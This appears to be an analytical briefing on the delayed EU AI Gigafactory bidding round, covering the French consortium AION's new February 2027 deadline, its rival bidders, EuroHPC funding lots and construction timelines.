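AION has until 17:00 Luxembourg time on 4 February 2027 to submit its bid, 12 weeks later than originally planned. It can use the extra time to decide which data centres to include, obtain firm commitments from investors and finish its talks with Mistral.

The delay probably helps AION's rivals more than it helps AION. ÆTHER, the other French consortium, has more time to buy its land near Strasbourg and secure a larger grid connection. AI Gigafactory Northern, the Nordic-Baltic group, announced its plans on 16 November, four days after the original deadline. The Polish groups have more time to find capital, and OVHcloud could still form a third French consortium. AION may therefore face more and stronger bids than it would have in November.

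If EuroHPC still requires binding national commitments six weeks before bids close, the French government would have to confirm its €100 million by 24 December 2026. Neither AION nor ÆTHER can win without that commitment.

The Lot 2 deadline of 30 December affects AION only indirectly. Winners in Lot 2 may be able to order chips and sign up customers several weeks earlier. If fewer than three large bids succeed, EuroHPC would have money left over. The €200 million set aside for one large site in Phase 1 would cover the EU's share of two medium-size sites, but it is unclear whether EuroHPC could move it between the lots.

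Spain's Lot 2 bid could still run into difficulty. The Spanish state is the consortium's largest shareholder, and RT reported that Pedro Sánchez's party lost the election of 29 November, so an outgoing government may be in charge when the bid is due.

The later timetable gives AION only a little more time to build. Its first stage would have to open between late September 2028 and early January 2029, which is probably still too early for Ardian and Verne's campus near Paris. France's plan to start using the computing time in 2027 now looks unrealistic, because even on the faster schedule AION would have only about nine months after signing to build the first stage and pass EuroHPC's audit.
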